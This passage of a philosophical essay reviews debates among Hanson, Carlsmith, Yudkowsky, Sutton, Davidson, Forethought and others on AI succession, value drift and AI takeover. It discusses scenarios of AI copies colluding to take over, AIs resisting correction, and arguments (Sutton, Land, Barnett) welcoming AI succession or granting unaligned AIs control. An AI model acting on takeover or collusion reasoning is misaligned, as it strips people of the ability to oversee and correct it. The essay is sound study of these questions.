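Carlsmith also objects that laws may not protect humans if AIs have most of the hard power, meaning the ability to use force. Hanson's comparison with retirees is only partly reassuring, because workers expect to grow old and most have parents, whereas AIs have no prospect of becoming human. AIs might still want to uphold property law among themselves, and Hanson is right that robbing one group can set a precedent for robbing another. But robbers can often limit the precedent by clearly defining who may be robbed. European settlers in North America, for example, honoured each other's land titles while taking land from the people who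 already lived there.

Hanson is also calm because he thinks humans might keep up by becoming software. He expects engineers will eventually be able to emulate individual human brains on computers, and that these emulations, or "ems", could long remain cheaper than AIs at many important tasks. That would leave a good deal of power with minds he considers far more human than other kinds of AI. This won't comfort people who don't think a copy of their brain would be one of them.

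### AIs against humans, or AIs against each other

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought it missed part of Hanson's point. The commenter read Hanson as objecting to people treating AIs as a single group with a common interest. Clever people could, in principle, join forces and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they don't think of themselves as a team and have little to gain from becoming one. The commenter expects future conflicts to divide people and AIs along other lines, rather than setting humans against AIs.

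If so, many takeover stories are less plausible. The commenter mentions one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which "Alex" is sometimes a single copy of an AI and sometimes the whole coalition of copies. Without a natural coalition, an AI that plans violence has to recruit others, and each one it tells might disagree and expose it, as in a human conspiracy. An AI trained to catch deception has no obvious reason to change sides just because the deceiver is also an AI.

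Someone replied that this assumes many of the AIs are robustly aligned, in which case takeover does seem less likely. A conspirator has to worry about informers only if some of those it approaches would rather keep the existing order. Copies of one system also resemble each other much more than clever people do, so they might trust each other more readily. Even if the AIs didn't unite, the outcome could be much the same for humans, just as civilians suffer when two opposing armies fight across their fields.

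Still, the objection has considerable force. AIs that are divided among themselves may want human allies, and humans who still own things and control institutions have something to offer them. Humans benefit most while their help is useful, so the benefit could disappear as AIs do more of the work.

### Strange descendants without AI

Even if Hanson is wrong about AIs, and they turn out to be very unlike us, he can still argue that our human descendants will be unlike us too. In a 2012 comment on a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he wrote that their concerns depended little on how artificial or how intelligent our descendants would be. He thought their worries followed from the fact that faster change increases conflict between generations.

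He gives the fuller argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a blog post from the spring of 2023. He assumes that humans are culturally very malleable, that their cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at about the pace of technological and economic change, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present speed, a culture would change as much in twenty years as it now would in a thousand. Our descendants would then have very different values from ours and more power, and some of them would arrive while we were still alive.

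Hanson thinks this is close to the usual nightmare, in which a single AI suddenly takes over. The gradual version gives older minds a better chance of living quietly on their investments, but he doesn't think anything guarantees it. He asks people who fear AIs much more than human descendants how sure they are that a fast-changing human society would spare its elders. The question is fair, but there is some evidence that it would. Industrialisation transformed many societies within a lifetime or two, and the young didn't generally kill the old. Children who reject their parents' religion usually still love their parents.

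Katja Grace, in Lantz's paraphrase of her debate with Hanson, suggests that people's core values, such as wanting to experience happiness, may have stayed much the same while their ideas about how to achieve them changed. Hanson answers that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us, and that people mostly can't tell which of their goals are fundamental. They may not know, for example, whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. He also asks what exactly people want to preserve. Someone might accept losing a song as long as hip hop survives, losing hip hop as long as there is music, or losing music as long as people enjoy something complex and expressive. Hanson sees no principle for where to stop.

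Grace replies that she has a reason to preserve whatever she values. She may be unsure where to draw the line, but some cases are clear. She is confident that a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger goes up lacks whatever she cares about, even if she can't define what that is.

Hanson and Grace also disagree about whether market pressure would keep AIs conscious. Hanson suggests that if people care whether their assistants and cooks have experiences, they will pay for ones that do, and he guesses that they would value those at least 5 per cent more. Grace thinks some customers might prefer assistants with no inner life. Her guess seems at least as plausible, and if she is right, the market pressure that Hanson trusts to shape AIs could remove their consciousness, which many people consider the most important thing about their descendants.

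Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, uses the argument from drift against Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He objects that if training reveals as little about what a mind will later want as they claim, the same reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by training or selection. People have told him that AIs will change faster, or that humans are less pliable. He doesn't see why clock time should matter, rather than how much experience the creatures have during the change, and he thinks culture makes humans quite pliable.

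He also rejects the pessimistic premises. He thinks that joy may be common, that past training may tell us something about later behaviour, and that people may have a long period in which to keep rewarding AIs for behaving well. When a forum reposted his essay in 2026, Falk Lieder argued in the comments that even the taste for sweeteners was predictable, because an animal with limited perception needs some signal that it has found sugar, and a new substance that resembles sugar closely enough will trigger it. Erich Grunewald doubted that anyone could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in the same way.

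Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid condemning human descendants if something keeps human values within limits that don't apply to AIs. Grace suggests that our biology does this. How strongly it does so has to be measured, and neither side can settle the question by pointing out that values change.

### What the Greeks would have wanted

Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them, and most of us are. Carlsmith points out that almost anyone would be glad of whatever process gave them their values. If we accidentally created a civilisation devoted to causing as much suffering as possible, its members would be glad that we hadn't interfered, but that wouldn't show we had been right.

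He proposes first asking whether the Greeks themselves would, on reflection, regret our values. There is a traditional reason to hope that they wouldn't. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone explained to him why no person is by nature another's property, perhaps he would agree. In that case, stopping later generations from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI will very probably destroy everything of value, took roughly this view when he debated Hanson. In Lantz's paraphrase, he expected an average ancient Greek to get over the shock of the modern world, see a lot of good in it and endorse most of our attitudes. Hanson listed changes the Greek might mind: we have abandoned his gods, neglect family lineages, talk back to our elders and care more about romance than family duty. Mowshowitz answered that many ancient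 people worshipped for practical reasons and would be fine with stopping once those reasons no longer applied.

Their disagreement makes Hanson's advice awkward. If Mowshowitz is right, the Greeks lost little by letting go, but only because later people came to value things the Greeks would have valued on reflection. This gives us no reason to trust a process that lacks that tendency. Hanson thinks argument has little to do with how values change and that people mostly go along with their circumstances. If he is right, the Greeks might have been horrified by us even after careful thought. Their failure to control us would then have been bad by their standards, and it's hard to see why we should copy it.

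Carlsmith accepts Hanson's facts for the sake of argument, and supposes that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants were like paperclippers to us and made a world we would find worthless even if we understood it fully. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to exert more control over human descendants as well as over AIs. This needn't mean fixing today's opinions for ever, since people could leave room for changes they would endorse on reflection. It needn't mean brainwashing anyone either, because influencing which people come to exist differs from altering people who already do. Yet Carlsmith admits that the idea of controlling future people's values still makes him uncomfortable. He thinks Hanson is right to notice the discomfort, and that people who work on AI alignment ought to feel it too.

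Hanson could deny that he would be horrified. In an interview for Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said that he doesn't place much importance on the future sharing all his cultural values or habits. He mainly wants people to be alive and doing things they find worthwhile, and wants humanity to grow in capacity, wisdom and extent. He would be happy with a very large future whose inhabitants found their lives about as meaningful as most humans have found theirs.

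Someone with such broad tastes can consistently accept a great deal of drift, but that doesn't give people with narrower tastes a reason to accept it. Even Hanson's tastes have a limit, because a galaxy full of machines that found nothing meaningful would fail his own test. He avoids that worry by predicting that it won't happen. According to Lantz, he called the paperclipper a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary setting he could imagine would produce.

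Hanson also has a moral reply, which compares descendants to children, whom parents raise to be like themselves but also allow to choose for themselves. He thinks it would have been bad if the engineers of 1960 had decided what all later computers could be like. When Grace objected that those engineers did build the computers they wanted, Hanson agreed but said they hadn't tried to constrain all the others. This is a good reason to leave later people room to choose, but it doesn't help us decide which people or machines to create, and their choices will depend partly on what their makers gave them.

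Hanson himself has grown less trusting of change in recent years. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says he loves his culture deeply but has come to see it as broken. He now fears that humanity is losing the ability to adapt. According to the summary of his interview on The Trajectory, a podcast about successors to humanity, he warns that without a radical change of course the present world order will probably collapse and something more adaptive will replace it.

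In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that capitalism can drive the evolution of AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift. People could prevent this by loving AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or by fearing AIs so much that they tie them to human culture by law. He recommends an attitude between the two.

Hanson favors letting go only in a limited sense. He wouldn't choose the values of later generations, but he wants a particular process to determine them, and he thinks the wrong laws could ruin that process. So he and Carlsmith disagree partly about how far to trust competition. One reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to be more adaptive, since the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether.

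### Others who welcome successors

Hanson borrowed the phrase "mind children" from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) is an early and unusually cheerful account of human replacement. He believed that culture had long been growing less dependent on biology and that intelligent machines would end that dependence. Humans would benefit from the machines' work for a while, then fade away like elderly parents. He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us and would find it useful to do so. People who didn't want to fade away might transfer their minds into machines.

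Moravec's hope therefore depends on continuity, and so on what the machines actually keep. A museum can preserve a people's songs and tools after the people are gone, but few of those people would have thought this a good substitute for surviving.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, relies more on the claim that succession is inevitable. He gave a talk called *AI Succession* in 2023 and set out the argument in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. Sutton concludes that AIs or technologically augmented humans will succeed people as we know them. He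 sees this as a stage in the history of the universe, following the formation of stars and the beginning of life, and thinks we should be proud of it.

The prediction could be right without being a reason for pride, just as the certainty of death isn't a reason to stop practising medicine. Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. The comparison with offspring would be more convincing if the AIs had some of the qualities that make parents proud of their children.

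His case for decentralised cooperation doesn't depend on inevitability. In 2025 lectures he compared calls for central control of AI with calls for central control of people, and attributed both to fear of others. He thinks people prosper when agents with different goals cooperate by choice, and that the same can be true of people and AIs. He also said in the interview with Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. If he means this, he needs some way to stop AIs from imposing change, and he has to reject any succession that is forced on people.

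Since the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land has written about capitalism and artificial intelligence as a single process that uses humans to build itself. He welcomes this process, though he doesn't expect humans to survive it in recognisable form. He also rejects the orthogonality thesis. He thinks that what Bostrom and Omohundro treat as useful means, such as survival and resources, are the only ends that powerful minds really have, so he doesn't take the paperclipper seriously.

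Effective accelerationism, an online movement that started in 2022, borrows part of this outlook but has a more optimistic tone. Its founders declared no special loyalty to biological life and wanted markets and technology to expand intelligence as fast as possible. Many people who use the label want much less, perhaps only lighter regulation, and expect humans to benefit.

The main objection to Land is that what wins need not be good, as Carlsmith's example of the locusts illustrates. Even if Land is right that every powerful mind will want more power, that forecast gives a person who cares about music or kindness no reason to adopt the winner's tastes. Anyone who defines the good as whatever wins would have to call any future good, whatever it was like.

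The same objection applies to Hanson wherever he recommends a culture because it is adaptive. It applies less when he asks for lives that people find meaningful, since the winners could fail to meet that standard.

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that he would be happy to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and grant them some control of the future, as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values. He vehemently disagrees with many humans, but he still respects their autonomy and doesn't want to take away their legal rights. He sees value in satisfying an AI's preferences for their own sake, and doesn't argue that the winners will be better. He thinks privileging human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of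 view, and he doesn't have much faith in humans' natural kindness.

It is a strong argument for giving AIs some legal standing if they have preferences that matter morally. A critic could still doubt that every system that pursues goals has such preferences, since an AI might pursue a goal without experiencing success or disappointment. Barnett presumably also accepts that respect for autonomy has limits, since people have no right to kill their neighbours just because they want to.

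Giving AIs only some control could also be difficult. A country can give each child a vote at eighteen without handing over all control at once, because new generations arrive slowly. But AIs are easy to copy, as Hanson's argument about wages assumes. If every copy had the same say as a human, AIs could soon have nearly all the control, and the result would depend on whose AIs copied themselves fastest.

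People can also welcome successors while insisting on a say in what they are like. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligent AI has a significant chance of causing human extinction, but doesn't share their near-certainty. One of his reasons is that such an AI might itself be humanity, or preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity, and so be our worthy descendant. The other is that people might be able to design it to be humble, cautious and willing to act with others, which he thinks we should aim for.

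## How distrust of AI spreads to other people

Hanson compares AIs with our future descendants, but the comparison also works with people alive now. If a future optimised for slightly wrong values would be almost worthless, a neighbour with slightly wrong values could ruin the future as thoroughly as a machine could. Carlsmith takes this reasoning to its limit in *An even deeper atheism*, which works as a reductio because the conclusion casts doubt on some of the assumptions that lead to it.

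Carlsmith knows that people who work on AI risk are tired of hearing "aligned with whom?" They argue that if AI is about to kill everyone, debating whose values it should serve wastes time and could encourage rivals to race. He agrees that people sometimes have to set aside their quarrels to face a common danger. But anyone who calls AIs the common danger has already assumed much of what Hanson disputes. Carlsmith also thinks we can learn from the human case, because people have long experience living with others whose values differ from theirs.

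### From machines to friends

Some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome futures that Yudkowsky cited to illustrate the fragility of value, such as endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people wonderful experiences of things that aren't happening. If they still held these views on reflection, they would be paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standard. Carlsmith is not a fan of experience machines, but he would give up a lot to get a universe full of bliss instead of one full of paperclips.

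People can agree about nearly everything and still want opposite futures. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians care only, or mainly, about reducing suffering. They tend to think alike and often belong to the same blogging communities, and any of them would give a painkiller to a stranger in pain. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Classical utilitarians might even come into conflict with each other, if each settled on a slightly different idea of the best pleasure and thought the others were wasting matter on theirs.

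Carlsmith quotes Alexander's explanation, which compares moral theories to San Francisco's train lines. The lines share a track through the city and then run to towns far apart. People build their theories from the same everyday cases, such as stealing from the poor, so the theories give the same answers about those cases but different answers about cases nobody has faced, such as what to do with a galaxy. Selfish people can disagree even without a theory. If Bob wants everything for Bob and Sally wants everything for Sally, neither would like the other's universe, even though their desires are of the same kind.

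The argument also applies to your later self, because reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might slightly change your values in ways you didn't reason your way to. If slight changes are fatal, the only person you can safely trust to rule the universe is yourself at this moment. Hanson accused people of othering AIs, and someone who reasoned this way would be othering everyone else too, including their later self.

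Carlsmith says this isn't Yudkowsky's view, since Yudkowsky has some trust in other people. But he claims that several of Yudkowsky's assumptions push in this direction unless something else holds them back. Anyone who distrusts all other minds also needs a reason to trust their own. One reader who commented on the essay distrusts their present self too, because power corrupts, and thinks they could only learn to use great power safely by reflecting alongside equals.

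### Ways to stop the slide

The argument rests on four assumptions: nearly all sufficiently intelligent agents seek power; whoever gets it will reshape the universe as much as they can to suit their goals; small differences in goals then destroy nearly all the value; and reflection has no fixed end point, so people who start with slightly different values may end up with different ones. Rejecting any of these assumptions stops distrust of AI from spreading to other people, and weakening one may be enough.

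A friend with strange values is harmless if she doesn't want to impose them, and fairly harmless if, like an easily satisfied AI, she wants only a limited amount. Even an ambitious friend does limited damage while other people can restrain her, just as the flawed goal in the earlier example of joy and understanding did little harm until the limits were removed.

The assumption about small differences also has weaknesses. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans, even as all-powerful rulers, would create something far better than a universe of paperclips. *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a comment on his essay, argues that people have no exact set of true values for a rival standard to miss. Working out what someone values always involves choices, such as what to do when he says different things at different times. This answers the fear of one's later self well, because nobody's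 values were ever precise enough for a small change, such as one caused by indigestion, to ruin them. It does less to reconcile people who want bliss with people who want an empty universe.

Each of these replies makes it harder to keep the original argument against AI unchanged. Carlsmith asks whether developers could give AIs wants that can be satisfied, if having such wants is what makes people safe. Trusting humans while distrusting every AI that isn't exactly right requires a relevant difference between people and machines. The usual candidate is that people, unlike machines, would come to agree if they thought for long enough.

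### Would people come to agree?

Yudkowsky has written that even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that cured him. He thought it extreme to say that there is nothing to argue about with another human, as one might say of a paperclipper. Carlsmith's commenters disagreed about how much this implies. One took Yudkowsky to assume that nearly all humans would reach much the same values on reflection. Another remembered him making a weaker claim, that people build their morality out of similar pieces and would end up in a small part of the space of possible goals. If value is very fragile, goals within that small part may still differ too much for one person to value the future another would choose.

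Carlsmith calls the idea that people have similar underlying values a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody in the debate has yet defended. People do share genes, bodies and ways of learning. One commenter suggested that our moral theories may mostly be excuses for our instincts, which differ much less than the theories do. People give conflicting answers when a survey asks whether to endanger one life to save ten, but the commenter guessed that they would act more alike if they were leaders who regularly had to make that choice.

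Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues at greater length that the case for expecting agreement is weak. People everywhere value health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement reveals little about what they ultimately want. People who seem to agree now may also diverge later, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Some past agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the federal government.

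Many societies have moved towards liberal values, which looks more encouraging. But much of the trend could be due to who happened to industrialise first or win the major wars, or to economic conditions that advanced AI would end. We also judge the trend by the values it gave us, as we do when we compare ourselves with the Greeks.

Very capable AI advisers could clear up the factual mistakes and bad logic that cause many moral disagreements, but they couldn't make people want the result. Someone buying a birthday present for his partner might suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead him to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. The essay estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without drawing them down, and that they give away about $50 billion.

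According to the essay, there is little reason to expect people to agree on the details if moral realism is false. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If moral realism is true, people might agree about what is right but not care about it, as some realists expect of AIs.

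In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Forethought researchers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill also defend the assumption behind this spread of distrust. They use "eutopia" for a future nearly as good as the best one humanity could realistically achieve. They think a "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion people live free and happy lives, war has ended and nature has recovered, might not come close to it. Its people could be wrong about how large a population should be or what happiness consists of, or they could mistreat conscious software, and so lose most of the possible value without noticing.

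In the simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several qualities, each scored between 0 and 1. With five independent qualities and every score equally likely, the average score for each quality is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 0.03. Only one future in a thousand scores above about 0.48. A single very low score can spoil an otherwise excellent future, much as severe depression can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. People disagree about which qualities belong on the list, so under this model they have reason to be wary of each other as well as of AI.

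Their way of measuring value lets readers check whether they accept this. If a wonderful but limited future has less than half the value of eutopia, then a 60 per cent chance of eutopia with a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than having that future for certain. Many people would refuse that bet if they could have the common-sense utopia for certain. They can still prefer better futures to worse ones, but they have little reason to regard most of their friends as paperclippers.

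Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it is surprisingly hard to construct a plausible theory that justifies refusing the bet. The most promising one subtracts all the bad from all the good, then applies a low cap to the value humanity can add. On that theory, a future with a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies good enough to balance them would be mostly great if it also included one common-sense utopia around a single star. That result is awkward, but some people will still be more confident that they should refuse the bet than they are in any theory of how to add up value.

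A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a 2026 forum discussion, warns against imagining that a future that loses most value, and so is worth a tiny fraction of the best one, must be barren. Our own world with all its pain removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best. A universe shaped by a friend's values could fall equally far short and still be full of happy people, whereas a universe of paperclips would have no happy people in it.

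Forethought's argument is a problem for anyone who trusts humans, but not AIs, to converge on the best futures. If those futures are a very narrow target, shared human preferences are too imprecise to lead everyone there. Convergence would need a cause outside us, such as much stronger arguments for one moral view, and that could also work on AIs and aliens. So either many kinds of mind would converge or hardly any would. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to argue that the target is wide enough for most humans to hit but too narrow for most AIs. That may be true, but it needs evidence about both humans and AIs.

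Someone who expects no agreement might conclude that they should gather as much power as possible. The essay argues against this with rough numbers. Suppose no minds converge, you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you ruled. Increasing your power a hundredfold would raise that to a millionth. Now suppose many minds would converge, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is worth on average 10 per cent of the best one. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand would then also gain about a millionth, and in the essay's view a person who devoted their life to this could do better. The essay makes an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, so its argument is weakest for the few people best placed to seize control.

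Trade is another reason not to seize everything. Most people might be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a minority of utilitarians could have the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Such bargains work less well between people who want the same resources for different purposes, and threats could ruin them. But people can make them without sharing values. One of Carlsmith's commenters imagined people who each want lots of tasty food and don't care if others starve, but who could all support building a machine that feeds everybody.

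### Sharing power without sharing values

Carlsmith draws a similar lesson, that much of the alignment problem can be seen as a problem about the balance of power. The argument for AI risk is frightening largely because it involves a single agent becoming superintelligent, taking over and rearranging all the matter within reach. That would be a catastrophe if a machine did it, but few people would trust their colleagues with the same power either. Human societies work without everyone having exactly the same goals because they rely partly on shared norms, but also on laws, rival centres of power and the fact that nobody can rule everyone else.

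This makes protection more important and steering less so. We normally judge a new neighbour by whether he will obey the law and whether anyone could stop him if he didn't. We don't require that he could be trusted with unlimited power. If an AI could never gain such power, developers could judge it the same way, and it wouldn't need to want exactly what we want.

But AI might destroy the balance. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes take false comfort from the prediction that there will be many competing AIs instead of one dictator. If one AI wants staples and another wants thumb-tacks, their rivalry won't make the world much better for us, and humans may not survive it. If our values are a very narrow target, having a variety of AIs doesn't make it likely that any of them will share those values. Competing AIs might also make bargains that leave humans out. Carlsmith shares Yudkowsky's basic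 worry that agents with nearly all the power and no concern for us would treat us badly. He concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect themselves, but needn't rule everyone else. He thinks liberal norms are a large part of how agents with different values could live together.

### The comparison with population growth

One reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay accepted that last worry but thought people often slide from it to the stronger claim that every additional powerful agent with different values makes us worse off. If that were true, population growth would be bad for each of us, because everyone born has their own values and reduces everyone else's share of power. The reader doubted that they would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion. They were just as doubtful that 8 billion humans would be better for them than 80 billion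 agents of human ability, nine-tenths of them AIs. They added that the mostly AI world could go very badly if the AIs were warlike, stayed outside human culture or naturally united against humans.

In the discussion, the reader explained that more people produce more inventions and more trade. If your share of the economy halves while the economy quadruples, you have twice as much as before. Someone replied that a smaller population would eventually become rich too, and you would then have a larger share of the distant future. The reader answered that without faster progress they would probably be dead by then. They mostly cared about living long and well, while the other person was thinking about who would control the galaxies. Population growth can help someone live longer and better while reducing their influence over the distant future.

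Someone else objected that population growth is harmless because most people care about each other. They guessed that about 1 per cent of people deal with others purely for gain, and said it would be terrible if 90 per cent did. The original reader thought selfish people would still obey the law and trade, to avoid being punished or cheated. That is true when they are likely to be caught, but as the objector pointed out, businesses also rely on employees and partners to behave reasonably when nobody is looking.

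The comparison shows that agents aren't a threat merely because their values differ from ours, but it doesn't show that AIs would be as harmless as babies. Children start out weak, depend on adults for years and learn to live among them. AIs could become powerful much faster and might one day manage without us. So whether more AIs would be good for us depends mostly on how much power they have and whether they need or care about us.

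### Would a human ruler be better?

If unlimited power is dangerous, a human who has it is dangerous too. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether it would be worse for a person to take over the world using AI or for an AI to do so itself. He calls the piece a rough research note and isn't very confident in it.

Davidson thought the AI models of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, while developers mostly reward models for seeming helpful and kind. Developers can also monitor a model far more closely than a society can monitor its citizens. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human.

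But an average person wouldn't take over the world, and neither would an average AI. An AI that did would be one whose training had gone badly wrong. Its values would be harder to predict than a human's, so they might be much worse. A human who did would probably be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed. Davidson argues that seizing power reveals more about whether an agent respects other people's freedom and property than about the future it wants. Developers might fail to make an AI accept correction but still give it fairly good goals. He also thinks humans are more likely than AIs to act out of sadism or revenge, and to make disastrous mistakes when handling threats. But a human ruler could avoid many of these mistakes by taking an AI's advice, and might become less cruel once nobody could challenge him.

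Davidson doubts that he can simply extrapolate from early chatbots. He expects developers to train future systems largely on automated tasks, which reward finishing the job and using resources well, whether or not the system is kind. An AI trained mainly this way might waste most of the future. He still leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

Readers of the note on LessWrong challenged this. One argued that systems trained by reward often learn goals their makers never intended, citing a system meant to identify tumours that learned to identify rulers instead. Researchers could work out what had gone wrong there, but the reader suspected that humans would find it harder to recognise the goals of more complex systems. The reader also thought an AI takeover much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction, because most human desires involve other people, and even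 a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs them alive.

Another reader replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed soldiers, workers and allies, but a ruler with advanced AI could replace them all, and might prefer AI companions to human ones. The first reader still thought extinction was far worse than dictatorship, because people under a dictator have some chance of a better future.

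That seems a strong reason to fear an AI takeover more when the AI is likely to kill everyone. It carries less weight when the AI would leave people alive, and Davidson's argument is more persuasive in that case. Someone else in the same discussion pointed out that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where it barely succeeds with worlds where it barely fails. An AI that was almost aligned is more likely than the paperclipper to have kept some human values, and making it obedient could give whoever commands it the same power.

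## The liberal alternative: living with agents whose values differ

People with different values can live together under a fairly small set of liberal norms. Nobody may hurt other people, take their things or force a way into their homes, and within those limits people may live more or less as they like. In *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclipper), Carlsmith asks how far these norms could extend to AIs whose values differ from ours. He thinks people too easily picture humans and paperclippers as the same kind of agent, each wanting to fill the universe with its own favourite stuff, and that this picture leaves out a large part of human ethics.

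### What the paperclipper shares with utilitarians

In theory, utilitarians with unlimited power would have the same reason as the paperclipper to kill everyone. Classical utilitarians would want "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and human bodies are a very inefficient use of atoms for that. Carlsmith points out that this objection, often made to negative utilitarians, applies equally to classical ones. A rule against killing doesn't help much if it gives way whenever the stakes are high enough, because here the stakes include billions of galaxies.

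One of Carlsmith's readers replied that most utilitarians propose nothing like this. The reader argued that they count whatever people themselves enjoy, including being left alone at home, so their theory already contains a good deal of liberalism. That is probably true of most utilitarians. But if a person's wish to be left alone is only one part of a total, greater benefits to others can outweigh it, whereas a person's refusal to let a stranger into their home normally settles the matter.

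Carlsmith says that paperclippers lack a quality he calls niceness. In an interview he discusses, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer that belonged to very slow aliens, whose society had something like factory farming. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman was nice, and so wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens as he escaped. On Carlsmith's account, a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight, so the aliens' wish not to die is a reason not to kill them, whatever else they want.

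We can give their preferences some weight without adopting them. Someone who tried to satisfy everybody's preferences equally would have to help sadists, and would have to make paperclips if there were enough paperclippers. Carlsmith's standard is that we should try to be agents that aliens wouldn't need to fear if they found they were about to create us. We would not kill or enslave them, and we would help them on their own terms when that required little sacrifice. Yudkowsky thinks niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AIs won't have it by default. If he is right, Carlsmith's standard still applies to how we treat AIs, but we can't expect the same treatment in return.

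### The neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith imagines a society like ours with one extra group, a sect that began in the 1960s, to see how much of the fear of AI remains when nobody's life or property is under threat. The sect's members are kind, cooperative and scrupulous about the law, but they like to spend their money on paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens, and the rich ones own warehouses. Carlsmith thinks a liberal should see no problem here. Other people listen to noise music, collect stamps or watch bad television while drunk, and nobody thinks their neighbours should stop them by force.

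Liberals think each person should get to decide what happens within certain boundaries, such as their body, property and private life. Carlsmith calls a preference about what others do inside their own boundaries a "meddling preference". Most theories of what makes the world good produce such preferences, because they assess the whole world, including other people's private lives. If you want as much happiness as possible, you have a reason to regret that the drunk man isn't listening to Mozart, if he would enjoy it more. A liberal can regret it too, but doesn't think this gives anyone the right to take away his television.

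Liberals limit what people may do in private. Parents may not torture their children in their living rooms, and many people think that countries may cross a border to stop a genocide. Carlsmith expects new cases if people become able to create conscious minds on home computers and make them suffer. But outsiders who intervene in such cases are usually protecting someone whose boundaries are being violated.

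Yudkowsky's examples fit this pattern. In his story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans decide to use force against aliens who eat their own conscious children. He also appealed to the suffering in the alien world to get Fridman to consider taking it over. These examples would be much less persuasive if the aliens only spent their money on dull things. Carlsmith thinks that if Fridman woke up among peaceful paperclip-makers who neither suffered nor enjoyed themselves much, he should probably leave them alone, though he might escape to another planet.

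One of Carlsmith's readers doubted that boundaries can settle this much. Parents tell children what to eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated without needing their consent. We distinguish this from abuse by asking what harms the child, but people disagree about what counts as harm. Even a new building arguably crosses a boundary if it blocks a neighbour's sunlight. Carlsmith concedes much of this. He doesn't know exactly when something becomes someone's property, whether wild animals have a right to their territory, or whether a government could tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor staple-lovers. He claims only that people have an ethic of this kind and have tested it to some extent, not that other minds would arrive at it.

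Vagueness in rules matters more with AIs than among people, because humans fill the gaps with judgements that most of them share, and an AI might fill them differently. Humans and AIs could still agree about many things, since nobody needs a theory of property to know that killing the owner is a violation.

### When they own nearly everything

Next, Carlsmith supposes that the people who like paperclips are cleverer, more productive and better organised than everyone else. Their work makes the whole society richer and healthier. Without deceiving anyone or breaking any laws, they grow quickly in number, own more and more of the capital and gain political influence. Analysts expect that within a few decades they will have more power than all other groups combined. Carlsmith also stipulates that they will keep respecting other people's rights. Everyone else will have a secure and, by our standards,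 very large space to pursue what they love. Most of the other resources within reach, including some twenty billion galaxies by the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, will become paperclips.

Carlsmith considers this outcome a catastrophic waste but not a conquest, since the distant galaxies aren't ours, although some enthusiasts for space settlement write as if they were. Other people could compete with the paperclip-lovers for those galaxies, but anyone who attacked the sect to get a better future would become the aggressor. The more kinds of difference people accept as reasons to use force, the more they will either fight or have to become alike.

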